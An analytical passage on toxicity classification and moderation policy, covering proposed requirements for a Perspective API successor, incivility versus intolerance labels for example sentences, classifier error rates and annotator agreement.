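Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements based on what went wrong with Perspective API. They had mainly researchers in mind, but most of the requirements also apply to moderation.

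| Requirement | What a successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | keep fixed, citable versions |
| Validity | state what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| Uncertainty | show how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Languages | report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | stay open-source, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
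| Transparency | open its weights, training data and labeling rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | publish the results of regular audits and what changed afterwards |
| Sustainability | draw on several funders, so that no single exit ends the service |

They find no classifier that meets even the first two together. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has 13 fixed categories and a model that may change while its name stays the same. A guard model's policy makes the definition explicit, but whoever writes the policy then controls the definition, and users track policy versions no more carefully than developers tracked model versions. A site could easily fix the last problem by dating and publishing each version of its policy.

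Context would help most with counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues think a tool with this information could distinguish them from the attacks they resemble. If the information is missing, they want the tool to report this instead of scoring the text as though context were irrelevant. But information about speakers can also cause a model to misjudge text. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that a speaker's linguistic identity could flip a model's judgement of whether a text was hateful, and that the share of flips varied by ethnicity. Larger models were more robust.

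Collecting such information also endangers privacy, most of all for people who are already targets. Sites can avoid much of this danger because they can judge many hard comments using only the earlier messages in the thread, which they already have. For example, whether "I completely agree" is intolerant depends on the post it answers, not on who wrote it. The meaning of a reclaimed slur, however, may depend on the speaker's identity. A site might do better to send such cases to a moderator than to keep a record of its users' race or sexuality.

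The requirement to report disagreement would let moderators see differences between groups of raters that an average hides. If 40% of all raters considered the vote sentence intolerant, but 90% of Muslim raters did, moderators would see both figures. They would still have to decide whose judgement should count for more.

Working with affected communities does not remove that decision. Hartmann and colleagues say that a definition can be legitimate without consensus if it honestly records systematic disagreement. That suits research, where a study can report several results, but a site has to either publish a comment or not. In a dispute between political parties, people may not agree on who is affected. Muslims have an obvious claim to be heard about the vote sentence, but supporters of every party could say they are a community that others abuse.

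Hartmann and colleagues have not tested a system against their proposed requirements or estimated the cost. For the organizational part, they cite the precedent of Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing. They ask Jigsaw to release Perspective API's models and labeling guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it.

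### Two labels for four sentences

A site that wants to protect equal standing can start by labeling tone and intolerance separately, as in some existing research datasets. These are the two labels for each of the four example sentences.

| Sentence | Uncivil? | Intolerant? | What a site could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: a housing policy is "complete bullshit" | yes | no | publish, perhaps after showing the writer a warning |
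| Vote: Muslims should kindly stop voting | no | yes | remove, or publish and answer |
| Identity: a gay Black man teaches at the local school | no | no | publish |
| Bus: a man said Black people are animals, and nobody objected | no, though it repeats abuse | no | publish |

The labels would flag the vote sentence for a moderator, but they do not determine whether it should be removed, which the philosophers disagree about.

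The rule also depends on how well software can apply the labels. Of every 100 memes that Herrmann and colleagues labeled, 44 were uncivil, including 13 that were tolerant, and another six were intolerant but civil. A flawless detector of incivility, used to remove intolerance, would wrongly remove those 13 and miss those six. GPT-5.1, prompted to detect intolerance directly, wrongly flagged 21% of the tolerant memes and missed 16% of the intolerant ones, which is also about 13 wrongly flagged and six missed per 100 memes.

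When most intolerance is rude, as in these memes, screening for intolerance instead of incivility has little advantage until the intolerance detector is accurate. The advantage should be larger in text debates where more of the intolerance is politely worded. Incivility detectors also make mistakes, and GPT-5.1 was worse at recognizing incivility than intolerance.

People apply the labels inconsistently. For intolerance, Herrmann and colleagues' two expert annotators reached an agreement of 0.78 (0 is chance level), but a trained non-expert reached only 0.37 with one and 0.42 with the other. Part of the gap may come from a second round of labeling, which covered the memes the experts had disagreed on. Ordinary moderators are probably more like the non-expert than the experts.

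Personal insults don't fit well under either of the two labels. A site that removed only intolerance would publish "You're an idiot" no matter how often the same person received it. A rule against harassment would have to track how many such messages each person receives, and a label on a single comment doesn't include that information.

Hostility between parties is also difficult because people may mean "Democrats are traitors" literally or only as abuse. Herrmann and colleagues count such attacks as intolerance if they delegitimize opposing views, but add that platforms may reasonably differ on whether to moderate them. A policy could use a narrower test, such as whether the writer calls for somebody to lose a right, an office or their safety. That test would exempt much ordinary abuse, but it would also miss speech that gradually persuades people that their opponents do not belong.

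The hardest cases are debates about who should have a right. "Foreign residents should not vote in local elections" and "Sixteen-year-olds are too young to vote" are both arguments for withholding a right from a group. Both are ordinary positions in democratic politics, but a guard model that followed the forum's definition literally might flag them. If the policy protected only the existing rights of adult citizens, it would allow courteous arguments for denying citizenship to a minority. If it instead listed protected characteristics such as religion and race, it would not cover Rossini's example of taking the vote from people on welfare. Whichever version the site chooses, it takes a position on a political question that its users may want to debate.
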